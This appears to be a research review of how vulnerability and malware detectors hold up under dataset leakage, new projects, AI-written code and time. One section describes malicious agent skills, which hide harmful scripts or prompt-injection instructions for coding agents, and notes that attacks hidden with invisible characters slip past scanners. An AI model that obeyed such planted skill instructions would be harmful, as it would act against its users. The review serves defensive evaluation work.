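In 2025, Safdar and colleagues trained a version of UniXcoder on their own collection, VulGate, and reported an F1 of 0.89 on PrimeVul data. They compare this with the 0.21 that Ding's team measured and call it a breakthrough in generalisation.

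The two F1 scores aren't comparable because the test sets contain very different shares of vulnerable functions. Safdar's team tested their detector on 7,422 vulnerable and 7,164 harmless functions, where flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.67. The detector's false positive rate works out at about 14%. If 2.7% of the functions were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul's test set, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.26.

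A recall of 91% with 14% false alarms would still be much better than anything Ding's team found. However, VulGate includes data from PrimeVul. Safdar's team say they removed any overlap, but their test set has more vulnerable functions than all of PrimeVul as published, so it is unclear what the set contains. They also don't describe a time-ordered split, so near-copies of test functions and functions from the same commit may remain in the training data.

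### Real-Vul and whole codebases

Even PrimeVul has a higher proportion of vulnerable code than a detector would meet when scanning a whole project. Real-Vul, by Chakraborty and colleagues, includes every function from ten C and C++ projects, among them Linux and the Chromium browser. Its test set has about 914,000 functions, of which 1,110 are vulnerable. Those 1,110 come from later fixes than the vulnerable functions in the training set. The team call the rest "uncertain" because some may have flaws that nobody has found.

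LineVul, the CodeBERT-based detector, had a precision of 96% on BigVul and 1% on Real-Vul. Its F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.02. The rarity of vulnerable functions in Real-Vul alone would have reduced precision to about a third. The rest of the fall came from a rise in the false-alarm rate, from about 0.2% to 12.6%.

LineVul's recall, however, rose from 84% to 90%, probably because of leakage. Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from BigVul, and this version of LineVul was trained on a random 80% of BigVul, so its training data probably included most of those functions. When Ding's team trained CodeBERT on BigVul, it detected under 3% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test set.

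Some of the Real-Vul figures also contradict each other. The team reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.58 for LineVul, but the reported recall and false positive rate imply a value of at least 0.79. This area measures how well a detector ranks vulnerable code above other code. The count of 114,629 false alarms agrees with the stated precision, so those two figures are safer to use.

### BenchVul and TitanVul

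Li and colleagues separated the test data from the training data altogether. Their test set, BenchVul, covers the 25 most dangerous types of weakness in the CWE catalogue, with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each. A language model filtered out changes unrelated to security, and the lead researcher then reviewed every pair. Seven other researchers checked 275 pairs and judged 92% correct.

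The reviewers also required each flaw to be understandable from the function alone. Risse's team, by contrast, found no such flaw among 151. The two teams probably applied different standards, with Risse's team requiring certainty that the flaw was real and Li's team requiring a fix that made sense within the function.

TitanVul, the matching training set, contains 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes from the same seven public collections. Li's team used one language model to assess each fix, a second to critique the assessment, and a third to score how likely the change was to repair a real vulnerability. They also removed anything that was in BenchVul.

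The table gives UniXcoder's accuracy after training on each collection. Guessing scores 0.5 on BenchVul.

| Training data | Held-out data from the same collection | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| SafeCoder | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.676 |
| CleanVul | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.674 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.517 |
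| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.730 |
| PrimeVul | 0.549 | 0.64 | 0.706 |

The model trained on BigVul had the best score on its own data and the worst on BenchVul. Programming language doesn't explain the poor result, because the model did hardly better on BenchVul's C and C++ samples. It caught 99% of the vulnerable functions in those samples by flagging nearly every function.

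The best evidence that labels matter comes from a further experiment by Li's team. UniXcoder scored 0.647 on BenchVul when trained on all the public collections combined, with duplicates removed but no filtering for quality. It scored 0.767 when trained on TitanVul, a filtered selection from the same sources. Filtering seems to have raised the score by about 12 points, though some of that gain may be because a language model filtered both TitanVul and BenchVul, so that they favour the same kind of fix.

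Results from Li's team suggest that language helps explain the differences between collections for PrimeVul and DiverseVul, which are mostly C and C++, although the team conclude that data quality explains the differences and language doesn't. TitanVul leads PrimeVul by about 13 points on all of BenchVul but by only 2.4 points on the 460 C and C++ functions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The PrimeVul model's accuracy is 0.71 on C and C++ and works out at about 0.63 on the other languages. For the DiverseVul model, the figures are about 0.70 and 0.60. Accuracy therefore falls by 8 to 10 points when these models are transferred to other languages, although the types of weakness also differ between the languages.

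### Does synthetic data explain the best score?

Li's team could not find 50 real examples of some weaknesses, so they had language models write the rest. One model invents a setting and an attack, a second writes the vulnerable code, a third repairs it, and a fourth checks the pair. For BenchVul, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the samples and GPT-4o checked them.

The team later used the same process to write 100 extra vulnerable training samples for each of the 25 weaknesses. Adding them to TitanVul raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul from 0.767 to 0.874. None of the new samples duplicated a test sample, but samples from one generator can share a style that a detector can learn.

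There are good reasons to suspect this happened. The team highlight a rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.83 on passwords written into code. The seven collections contain only 21 real examples of this weakness, so at least 29 of the 50 test examples must be synthetic. In the synthetic examples, the model that repairs the code adds comments explaining the original flaw and the fix, while the vulnerable version has no comments that hint at the flaw. If those comments stayed in the samples, a detector could use them alone to tell the two versions apart.

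TitanVul's rise from 0.584 on its own held-out data to 0.767 on BenchVul is also odd, because detectors normally do worse on unfamiliar data. BenchVul must be easier in some way, perhaps because it was carefully selected for clear, self-contained flaws or because its synthetic pairs are easy to tell apart.

However, accuracy rose for nearly all 25 weaknesses, including some with thousands of real examples, for which the team didn't need synthetic test samples. The gain on hard-coded passwords adds only about 0.9 points to the overall average. A shared generator therefore can't explain the whole 10.7-point gain unless synthetic samples are common across BenchVul. Li's team don't report separate scores for real and synthetic test samples, which would settle the matter. Until those scores are available, 0.767 is the safer figure, and even that may be somewhat high.

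### Detectors of leaked passwords and keys

Duplication can be far worse than in the vulnerability collections. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) examined SecretBench, a collection for training detectors of secrets, such as passwords and keys, left in code. It compared the 200 characters on either side of each candidate secret. Of 97,479 samples, 69.3% had an exact copy elsewhere in the collection and another 8.7% had a near copy. Most of the malicious npm packages in Backstabber's Knife Collection were also duplicates.

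They then trained four detectors on the 23,352 samples in seven programming languages. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing.

| Detector | All samples | Exact copies removed | Tested only on unique samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, pretrained part frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
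| LSTM, an older neural network | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The random forest's recall fell from 86% to 56%. On the full collection, it had looked nearly as good as the other detectors.

Leakage explains only part of these drops. Removing exact copies also cut the data by more than half, and the last test changed the training set as well as the test set. Unique samples may also be inherently harder to classify. Still, all four detectors performed worse at each step, and the fully fine-tuned model declined the least.

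### Leakage through pretraining

Removing copies from the training set does not help if a language model has already seen the test code in pretraining. Soltaniani and Ghafari think this is unlikely for SecretBench because access to it is restricted, but its samples come from GitHub, which is also a source of much pretraining data.

*On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared CodeSearchNet, which CodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 all had in their pretraining data, with five datasets for tasks such as translating and summarising code. In three of the five, 14% to 23% of samples had a near copy in CodeSearchNet.

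To find out whether this matters, they pretrained two versions of each model on about 129,000 pieces of code. One version's data included the overlapping samples and the other's had different code instead. They fine-tuned both versions in the same way and tested them on the overlapping samples.

With full fine-tuning, the version trained on leaked data did better than the clean one on all four tasks, but never by more than 1.3 points out of 100, and on two tasks the difference could have been due to chance. The advantage was more consistent with lighter methods of fine-tuning, which leave most of the model unchanged. The largest gap was in translating Java to C#, where the leaked version scored 70.0 and the clean one 58.8. Full fine-tuning probably reduces the advantage by overwriting some of what the model memorised.

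None of these tasks was vulnerability detection, so the result may not apply directly. Pretraining on a function's code doesn't teach a model whether the function is vulnerable. But large language models also train on web pages, including security advisories and descriptions of fixes, so their training data may contain the label as well as the code. A prompted model has had no task-specific fine-tuning to overwrite what it memorised. Time-ordered splits don't prevent this leakage once a model's pretraining data is newer than the test set, so PrimeVul becomes a weaker test with each new generation of models.

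### Copies in another language

A translated copy could leak in the same way, and the usual checks would probably miss it. If someone ports a vulnerable Java function to Python, almost every line changes but the flaw and the logic stay the same. A detector trained on the Java version could then recognise the Python one, which would look like successful transfer to a new language.

The checks by Ding's and Li's teams find only functions whose text is identical apart from spacing, so they can't find translations into another programming language. Soltaniani and Ghafari, and Hernández López and colleagues, used a looser method that compares the names and fixed values in two pieces of code. Among other things, it requires the two pieces to share at least 80% of all the distinct items that appear in either. Suppose a function has ten such items and a translation replaces three of them, for instance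 because the new language has different library functions. The two versions then share 7 of 13 items, or 54%, so the check doesn't match them. Replacing only two items still gives just 8 of 12, or 67%. Python programmers also tend to write file_name where Java programmers write fileName, which would change many more names.

Such a leak could arise with the Java-to-C# translation data, which pairs Java methods with their C# equivalents. About 23% of the pairs overlap with CodeSearchNet, which has Java code but no C#. A team that built a test from only the C# methods might find no copies in CodeSearchNet, even though it contains the Java equivalents of many of them.

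None of these four teams measured how often translated copies occur in datasets for detecting vulnerabilities or malicious code, or how much they raise transfer scores. There is reason to expect some, because Ladisa and colleagues found the same malware campaign in both npm and PyPI, and the two language models that wrote the synthetic samples for *Verify Before You Fix* may have written the same example in more than one language. Searching for matching text wouldn't find translated copies, but keeping every version of a problem on the same side of the train-test split, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* did, stops them from raising scores. Doing this for malicious packages would require knowing which ones belong to the same campaign.

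## Do detectors hold up on new frameworks, projects and coding styles?

Detectors do worse on projects they have not trained on. In the most careful test, on C and C++ code, a detector's accuracy on new projects fell almost to chance. There is much less evidence on frameworks and coding styles, since very few studies appear to test a detector on a framework it has not trained on, or on both human-written and AI-written code. There is better evidence on agent skills, a new format that bundles instructions and scripts for AI agents. Detectors built for npm and PyPI packages mostly failed on them.

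### What a framework changes

A web framework is ready-made code that handles the routine parts of a website, such as reading a visitor's request and querying the database. In most web vulnerabilities, user input reaches a security-critical function without enough validation (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*). Security researchers use "source" for a place where user input enters the program, "sink" for a security-critical function, and "sanitiser" for a function that makes input safe. All three differ between frameworks, even within one programming language.

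These two pieces of PHP both look up a book by the title that a visitor typed:

```
// WordPress
$wpdb->get_results( $wpdb->prepare(
    "SELECT * FROM books WHERE title = %s", $_GET['title'] ) );

// Laravel
DB::table('books')->where('title', $request->input('title'))->get();
```

Both versions are safe. The WordPress version takes the title from `$_GET`, and `prepare` escapes and quotes it before it enters the query. The Laravel version takes the title from a request object, and `where` sends it to the database separately from the query. A detector trained only on WordPress plugins might learn that safe queries contain the word "prepare", and then flag the Laravel code. It might also miss real flaws in Laravel programs, such as a visitor's input passed to `whereRaw`, which puts text into a query exactly as written. The detector would have had little chance to learn from WordPress plugins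 that this is dangerous.

### Six models on WordPress plugins

Neef's team gave six language models the full source code of four WordPress plugins, which ranged from about 12,000 to 352,000 lines of PHP. Each plugin had one known vulnerability that an outsider could exploit without logging in. The vulnerabilities were SQL injection, path traversal, remote code execution and stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on the site that then runs in other visitors' browsers. The models worked as agents that could open files and run tools. Each model was run three times with each of five prompts on every plugin, for a total of 60 attempts per model.

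Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the known flaw in 63% of its attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.5 found it in 47% to 48%, and two Qwen models found it in 35% and 37%. The free version of Semgrep, a rule-based scanner, found none of the four flaws and raised 19 other alerts.

No model found the cross-site scripting flaw in 90 attempts. Excluding that plugin, Claude's rate was 84%. The plugin with the flaw passed the visitor's text through esc_attr, a WordPress sanitiser, but then rewrote the result in a way that let a script through. Models that examined those lines reported them as safe because of the escaping, without accounting for how the later step changed the sanitised text. The vulnerable feature is also off by default, which may have led some models to dismiss it.

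The models did better when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for. Longer prompts with a step-by-step procedure made little difference overall. A real reviewer would not know the type of flaw in advance, though Neef and colleagues point out that one could repeat the prompt for each common type. That would also multiply the findings to check. The 360 reports already contained more than 1,600 findings, including 48 in a single report by Claude. The team checked only whether the known flaw was among them, so the study has no false positive rate.

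Results also varied between identical runs. For a given plugin and prompt, Gemini gave the same result all three times in 95% of cases, but the Qwen models did so in only 50%.

These models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The bigger limitation is that all four plugins are for WordPress, which by one estimate runs over 42% of all websites and is probably very common in the models' training data. The study doesn't measure how much worse the models would do on a framework that is rarer in that data.

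### Tests on an unfamiliar framework

To test directly whether detectors work on new frameworks, researchers would train one on applications built with one framework and test it on applications built with another, keeping the language and types of weakness the same. The closest published work tests something slightly different.

*RealVul* (2024) presents a detector for web applications and tests it on data from several sources, where its F1 was well above the baseline's. Data from different sources can still share frameworks, so this doesn't show that the detector works on new ones. But it searches for possible SQL injection by looking for code that joins text into a query, rather than for the functions that run queries. This should help it work on new frameworks, because the function names differ between frameworks but the code that joins text looks similar in most of them.

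*Trace Gadgets* (2025) ran a fine-tuned CodeT5+ model on Java web services from software containers with over a million downloads each. The model led researchers to two previously unknown vulnerabilities, one in the build server Atlassian Bamboo and one in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps. The Bamboo flaw let them create an administrator account. So a trained detector can find serious flaws in widely used applications, but two discoveries are too few to estimate its recall.

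### New projects, new kinds of fix and later dates

The effect of new projects is better documented. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, built a test for C and C++ that separates three kinds of shift. They combined the PrimeVul, TitanVul and VulGate datasets, kept seven types of memory and resource weakness, and removed exact duplicates, which left 8,065 pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version. The test contains no unrelated harmless code, so a detector can't score well just by recognising the kind of function in which flaws occur.

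They created the shifts in a fixed order:

1. They held out whole projects, including the database PostgreSQL.
2. From the remaining pairs, they held out vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024.
3. They grouped the rest by the text of the lines that each fix changed, separately for each type of weakness, and held out entire groups. The detector had then seen the type of weakness in training but not that kind of fix.

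The main detector was CodeBERT, fine-tuned with an extra objective that trains it to separate vulnerable code from patched code. Its overall accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how often it classified both functions in a pair correctly. The pair counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Test group | Pairs | Accuracy | Both functions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
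| Familiar code | 398 | 65% (both groups together) | 39.5% |
| New kinds of fix | 178 | 65% (both groups together) | 22.5% |
| Later dates | 121 | 57.4% | 19.8% |
| New projects | 148 | 51.7% | 18.9% |

The 65% is also a calculation, from the overall accuracy and the two lower rows.

The detector may have scored below 25%, the rate for guessing, because it usually gave both functions in a pair the same label, as GPT-4 did on PrimeVul's pairs. This explanation is simpler than that of Ievtushenko and colleagues, who think the detector systematically misjudges the fix. Their figures imply that it gave both functions the same label in 97 of the 148 pairs from new projects. Of the other 51 pairs, it labelled 28 correctly and swapped the labels in 23, only slightly better than chance. On the later vulnerabilities, it gave different labels in only 30 pairs, but 24 of those were correct.

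That contrast supports the team's conclusion that new projects are harder than later dates, although the numbers are small. The difference may be exaggerated because the team set the new projects aside first, so that group can also contain vulnerabilities from 2024 and unfamiliar kinds of fix.

The detector also made different errors on new projects than on later code. On new projects, it wrongly flagged 50.7% of patched functions. On later code, its most common error was missing vulnerabilities (45.5% of them). The team suggest that unfamiliar conventions, macros and library calls make patched code from a new project resemble the vulnerable code in the training data. Inside the model, patched functions from new projects were indeed slightly closer to the average vulnerable training function than to the average patched one, which was true of no other group. This doesn't show which features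 of a new project cause these false alarms.

The test was easier than real use in one respect. The team shortened long functions to the lines that the patch changed and up to eight lines around them, which isn't possible in real use because the flaw's location is unknown.

### Can distance from the training data warn of errors?

If a detector could recognise unfamiliar code, it could pass that code to a person instead of guessing. To test this, Ievtushenko and colleagues used CodeBERT to turn each function into a list of numbers called an embedding. They rescaled the embeddings so that a few dimensions would not dominate the rest. They then measured each new function's distance from the nearest training function as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so the distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

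The distance was fairly good at recognising unfamiliar code. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.739, which means an unfamiliar function had a greater distance than a familiar one about 74% of the time. The team picked the best of many settings using the same test groups, so the figure is probably a little high.

Accuracy also fell with distance from the training data. CodeBERT correctly classified 83.4% of the nearest tenth of test functions but 47.9% of the farthest tenth. Near-copies of training functions may explain part of the higher score, because the team removed only exact duplicates.

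But a function's distance from the training data only weakly predicted whether the detector would get it wrong, with an AUROC of 0.593, where 0.5 is guessing. The published figures imply that if a company sent the farthest 40% of functions to human reviewers, the detector's accuracy on the rest would be about 67%, only slightly better than its 61% on all functions. One reason is that the later vulnerabilities were the farthest from the training data on average, yet the detector did better on them than on new projects.

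The team also used CodeBERT's distances to predict the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a larger model they fine-tuned on the same data. This worked even less well, with an AUROC of 0.556. Qwen's own confidence gave little warning either. Its accuracy fell from 68% on the nearest code to 54% on the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

A different measure predicted false alarms better. It compares each patched function's distance to vulnerable training functions with its distance to patched ones. The detector wrongly flagged 9.4% of the tenth of functions that leaned most towards the patched side (about 8 of 85), compared with 58.8% of the tenth that leaned most towards the vulnerable side (about 50 of 85). The pattern was weaker in between, and the AUROC for predicting false alarms was at most 0.636. The measure might help reviewers decide which alarms to check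 last, but it isn't reliable enough to dismiss alarms automatically.

### How AI-written code differs

AI models now write much of the code that detectors have to check. Detectors might cope well with it. *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (2023) argues that models learn from human code and so increasingly reproduce human patterns, including the bad ones.

The largest comparison of human-written and AI-generated code found clear differences, though it used old models. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared 285,249 Python and 221,795 Java functions from public projects with versions that GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from each function's description. It used Semgrep to search all the versions for vulnerabilities.

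| Semgrep results | Human | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with an alert | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java functions with an alert | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Command injection alerts, Python | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Alerts for sensitive data in logs, Java | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| Alerts for passwords or keys in code, Java | 784 | 1,737 | 5,199 | 901 |

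Human-written Python code triggered 13,157 alerts for failing to check for unusual conditions, compared with 8,214 for Qwen's code and 1,539 for GPT-3.5's. A detector trained on human code would therefore have learned from a different mix of weaknesses than it meets in AI code. These alerts are not confirmed flaws, and such rules can also miss a lot, as Semgrep's failure on all four WordPress plugins showed.

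The AI-written functions were also much shorter. Human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines, and the models' averaged 4.5 to 6.9. A detector that relies on size might therefore pass short AI-written functions too easily. The small models that Weissberg and colleagues tested seem to rely partly on size.

Cotroneo and colleagues also describe AI code as more repetitive than human code. Their alert counts for Python are good evidence of this. The models triggered many more alerts than humans did but no more types of alert, and their flagged functions had 1.75 to 2.1 alerts each, compared with 1.6 for humans. Their token counts for Python are less convincing. The models used 60,000 to 63,000 distinct tokens and humans used 71,000, but the human code was about twice as long in total, and longer text almost always contains more distinct words.

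In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that nearly identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects because the same models wrote them. If so, a detector that learned a few templates might catch many flaws. But they don't count these templates. They also identified AI-written code using a classifier that was only 71.8% accurate. Its precision and recall imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. In the popular GitHub projects they studied, it labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written, less than expected even if humans had written them all. The false positive rate may differ on recent code, since the human-written test samples were from 2008 to 2010. Even so, the study can't reliably show how AI-written code differs.

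### Has anyone tested one detector on both?

No published study seems to have compared the same detector on matched human-written and AI-written code. *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of labelled C and C++ functions that language models wrote for real projects, should make this comparison possible. It proposes future research on whether detectors trained on human code, such as LineVul, have a lower F1 score on AI-written functions.

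In *Secure Coding with AI*, Sami (2025) used scanners and manual checks to find 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that developers had obtained from GPT models. GPT-4.1 detected 46 of them, Claude Opus 4.1 45 and GPT-5 44, a recall of about 80%. The 56 exclude any flaws that both the scanners and the manual checks missed, so the true recall could be lower. Without a similar set of flaws in human-written code, one can't tell whether AI authorship made detection easier or harder.

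### Agent skills as a new format

An agent skill is a folder that an AI coding agent uses to learn how to do a task. It contains a Markdown file of instructions, called SKILL.md, and often scripts. The agent reads the instructions when they are relevant to a task and may run the scripts with the user's permissions. People share skills on public registries such as ClawHub, much as they share packages on npm.

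Attackers can hide harmful code in a skill's scripts, put harmful instructions in its text (prompt injection), or split an attack between the two. Some of the code is not new. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a skill called math-calculator whose reverse shell is identical to one in a malicious PyPI package except for the attacker's address. Skills are therefore a good test of whether package detectors still work when similar attacks are packaged differently.

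MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills are real attacks. A language model wrote 3,214 of the others, many of them based on real PyPI malware, and the team ran each one in an isolated environment to confirm that it worked as intended. The table shows five detectors of malicious packages and three scanners designed for skills. The FPR is calculated from the number of false alarms.

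| Detector | Built for | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP (learned) | Packages | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| MalGuard (learned) | Packages | 15.1% | 0.1% |
| OSSGadget (rules) | Packages | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| GuardDog (rules) | Packages | 15.4% | 1.2% |
| Bandit4Mal (rules) | Packages | 36.2% | 6.1% |
| Sentry, with a language model | Skills | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | Skills | 92.7% | 36.6% |
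| AI-Infra-Guard (language model) | Skills | 86.6% | 15.5% |

The two learned package detectors failed in opposite ways. SAP, which appears to be a version of Ladisa and colleagues' cross-language classifier, flagged 3,858 of the 4,000 harmless skills. Small size may be the cause, since most of that classifier's false alarms on npm were tiny packages, and a skill is often just a text file with a few short scripts. MalGuard raised only four false alarms but missed 85% of the malicious skills. Prompt injection, which package detectors can't be expected to recognize, explains only part of MalGuard's low recall. Pure prompt injections make up about a third of the malicious skills, so a detector that missed all of them could still have reached a recall of about 67%.

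Adding a separate tool for detecting prompt injection did not help. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the combinations with the highest recall flagged nearly every harmless skill. When both tools had to agree, some combinations had no false alarms, but their recall was 5% or lower. Guo, Jia and colleagues argue that harm often lies in the relationship between the code and the instructions. Installing a helper program can be normal or suspicious, depending on the skill's advertised task.

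The scanners built for skills, which read both parts together, did much better but raised many false alarms. Two of them, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner, caught a smaller share of prompt injections (74.8% and 83.1%) than of attacks in code (99.2% and 96.5%). According to the abstract, the strongest detector collapses on prompt injection, but in the detailed results Sentry's recall on these attacks is 97.6%.

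The ranking of detectors depends heavily on the choice of test samples. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills but only about 7% of the rest. Two accounts had published 81% of the real skills, and most of the real skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, a method that antivirus engines recognise well. As with the npm archives, a high score on real attacks can mostly reflect success against one or two campaigns.

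### A detector with fewer false alarms

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a scanner that works in two stages. It first searches a skill for 530 suspicious text patterns. If any match, GPT-5.4 mini reads the surrounding passages and judges whether the skill is malicious. On 150 handmade malicious skills and 1,500 real harmless ones, SkillGate had a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 1.13%.

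MalSkillBench cites a survey by the security company Snyk that found 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub, or 1.9%. At that base rate, if both detectors kept their measured error rates, about 57% of SkillGate's alarms would be correct, compared with about 8% of Sentry's. But the two were tested on different skills, and results can differ widely between tests. Cisco's scanner, also using GPT-5.4 mini, had a recall of 92.7% on MalSkillBench but only 18.0% in Yang's test. Much of the difference probably comes from the alarm threshold. Yang and colleagues counted only the scanner's most severe warnings, the setting that gave it the best F1, and its FPR was 0.7% instead of 36.6%.

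SkillGate's scores also fell on new data. On the separate samples that Yang and colleagues used to choose its settings, it caught 97.2% of malicious skills with no false alarms. On the main test, it caught 77%. About 10% of the malicious skills matched none of the 530 patterns, so the language model never processed them. The misses included attacks hidden with unusual encodings, such as invisible characters. Even when the model was given every file in full, it caught only 80.4%, which suggests that many of the misses were due to the model misclassifying skills.

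## Do detectors keep working as malicious code changes over time?

Most trained detectors miss more malicious code as the time between their training data and the code they scan grows. On npm, one detector caught 87% of malicious packages from 2021 but 39% of those from 2023. The decline is uneven, and on Android, malicious code from some later years was easier to detect than code from earlier ones. False alarms change much less with time, and where the code comes from can matter more than its date.

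### Eleven npm detectors on one benchmark

Guo, Liu and colleagues ran 11 npm detectors, in 16 variants, on the same 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. They kept the default settings for every year.

They began with 9,551 supposedly malicious package versions from five research collections and from mirrors that still held packages npm had deleted. They dropped 262 duplicates and 1,502 empty placeholders. Three experts then reviewed the other 7,787 and kept a version only if at least two of them found a recognisable malicious action. All three agreed on 97.4% of versions. The review removed 1,367 versions that earlier sources had listed as malware, about 18% of those reviewed.

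The experts judged only the parts of each package that GuardDog and OSSGadget, two of the tested tools, had marked as sensitive. If both tools missed the harmful code in a package, the experts may have rejected the package, which would make those two tools seem more accurate than they are.

The table leaves out EMPHunter, which ranks packages instead of classifying them, and three variants that each scored within about a point of one shown. SAP is the classifier by Ladisa and colleagues. The last column shows what precision would be if 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, roughly the rate Sejfia and Schäfer found on npm. That column and the FPR are calculated from the published results. The figures for Cerebro and MalPacDetector are approximate because their published accuracy doesn't quite match their precision and recall.

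| Detector | Method | Recall | FPR | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, reading the code | Rules | 98.7% | 85.5% | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| Packj, running the code | Rules | 95.5% | 63.9% | 56.8% | 0.1% |
| IntelGuard | Prompted, with retrieval | 93.8% | 1.5% | 98.2% | 6% |
| OSSGadget | Rules | 91.6% | 79.3% | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| GuardDog | Rules | 89.9% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 4% |
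| SAP, XGBoost | Trained | 83.5% | 4.3% | 94.5% | 2% |
| ProfMal | Trained | 77.5% | 1.7% | 97.6% | 4% |
| MalPacDetector | Trained | 73.8% | 1.3% | 98.0% | 5% |
| SAP, decision tree | Trained | 65.6% | 0.07% | 99.9% | 49% |
| Cerebro | Trained | 58.8% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 13% |
| GENIE | Rules | 46.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 32% |
| SocketAI | Prompted | 44.4% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 6% |

The two precision columns differ so much because 47% of the benchmark is malicious. Even the last column may overstate SAP's precision. The decision tree's 49% is based on about five false alarms, and the harmless packages were all among npm's most downloaded, whereas most of SAP's false alarms on live npm uploads came from tiny packages. Guo's team argue that popular packages make the test harder because large codebases set off more alarms, which may be true for most tools, if not for SAP.

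The mix of malicious and benign samples also affects which combination of tools looks best. Flagging a package when either IntelGuard or MalPacDetector flags it gave the study's highest F1, 97.0%, but raised false alarms from 108 with IntelGuard alone to about 206. If 1 in 1,000 packages were malicious, this combination's precision would be about 3%. Flagging a package only when both GuardDog and IntelGuard flag it gave a lower F1, 92.4%, with about 29 false alarms. Its recall was 86%, and its precision at the same 1 in 1,000 rate would be about 18%.

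### What code can do and what it is for

Guo's team explain these results by distinguishing what a function makes possible (capability) from the purpose it serves in a particular package (intent). Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 JavaScript functions that give access to sensitive resources. It catches nearly all malware but also flags most popular software. GENIE flags a package only when it finds strong evidence of theft, and it misses more than half the malware. GuardDog falls between them. It checks whether sensitive data reaches the network and ignores installation scripts that it recognises as legitimate.

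SAP's features provide little information about intent. About 65% of them count files by extension. The counts of suspicious words and encoded strings should indicate danger, but both were higher in the harmless packages, perhaps because popular packages contain more code. The team conclude that the decision tree flags only packages that closely resemble the 102 malicious samples in its training set.

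This fits the tree's five false alarms, but the features can't be the only explanation. SAP's XGBoost version uses the same features, yet it caught 18 points more malware and raised about 60 times as many false alarms. So the team's broader conclusion that features matter more than the choice of classifier doesn't hold for SAP.

The decision tree caught 79.3% of packages that both collected data and sent it away, but only 3.2% of those that did just one. A detector like this depends on malware doing several suspicious things at once.

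Some attacks also lie outside the code that a tool analyses. A malicious package can alter a web page in a visitor's browser, for example by adding a fake form. These tools mostly look for harm to the computer that installs the package. GuardDog caught 27% of the packages that alter web pages. IntelGuard caught 62.5% of them, compared with 98.5% of packages that sent out stolen data.

Another 1,362 malicious versions, or 21.2%, contained no malicious JavaScript. The attack was entirely in the installation commands in package.json, the file that describes a package to npm. GuardDog must have caught at least 715 of these 1,362 versions, because it missed only 647 malicious versions in total. The team's claim that these attacks are structurally undetectable by tools that analyse code is therefore too strong.

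### SocketAI against IntelGuard

Guo's team attribute the whole 49-point gap in recall between IntelGuard and SocketAI to how each system presents evidence to GPT-4.1 mini, and they emphasise the known malware that IntelGuard retrieves for comparison.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, however, because SocketAI's self-criticism, file limit and cautious scoring also lowered its recall. Malware often scored below its threshold of 0.5, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the recall. Running IntelGuard without its retrieved examples would be a better test of how much they help.

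SocketAI is also slow, taking 146 seconds per package compared with 2.55 for GuardDog. With 100,000 new versions a week, one machine would need about 169 days to scan a week's uploads with SocketAI and about three days with GuardDog.

### Why did Cerebro catch only 59%?

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that Cerebro caught 92.9% of npm malware when built on RoBERTa and 91.8% when built on BERT. Guo's team used the BERT version, so the drop to 58.8% is 33 points.

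Cerebro's age explains part of its drop from the original result. It caught 76.6% of the malicious packages from 2022, its best period, but only 27.0% of those from 2024 and 2025. Even its best period was 15 points below the original result, so there must be other causes. One is probably that Zhang and colleagues' training and test sets contained duplicates of each other's packages, which would have raised the original score.

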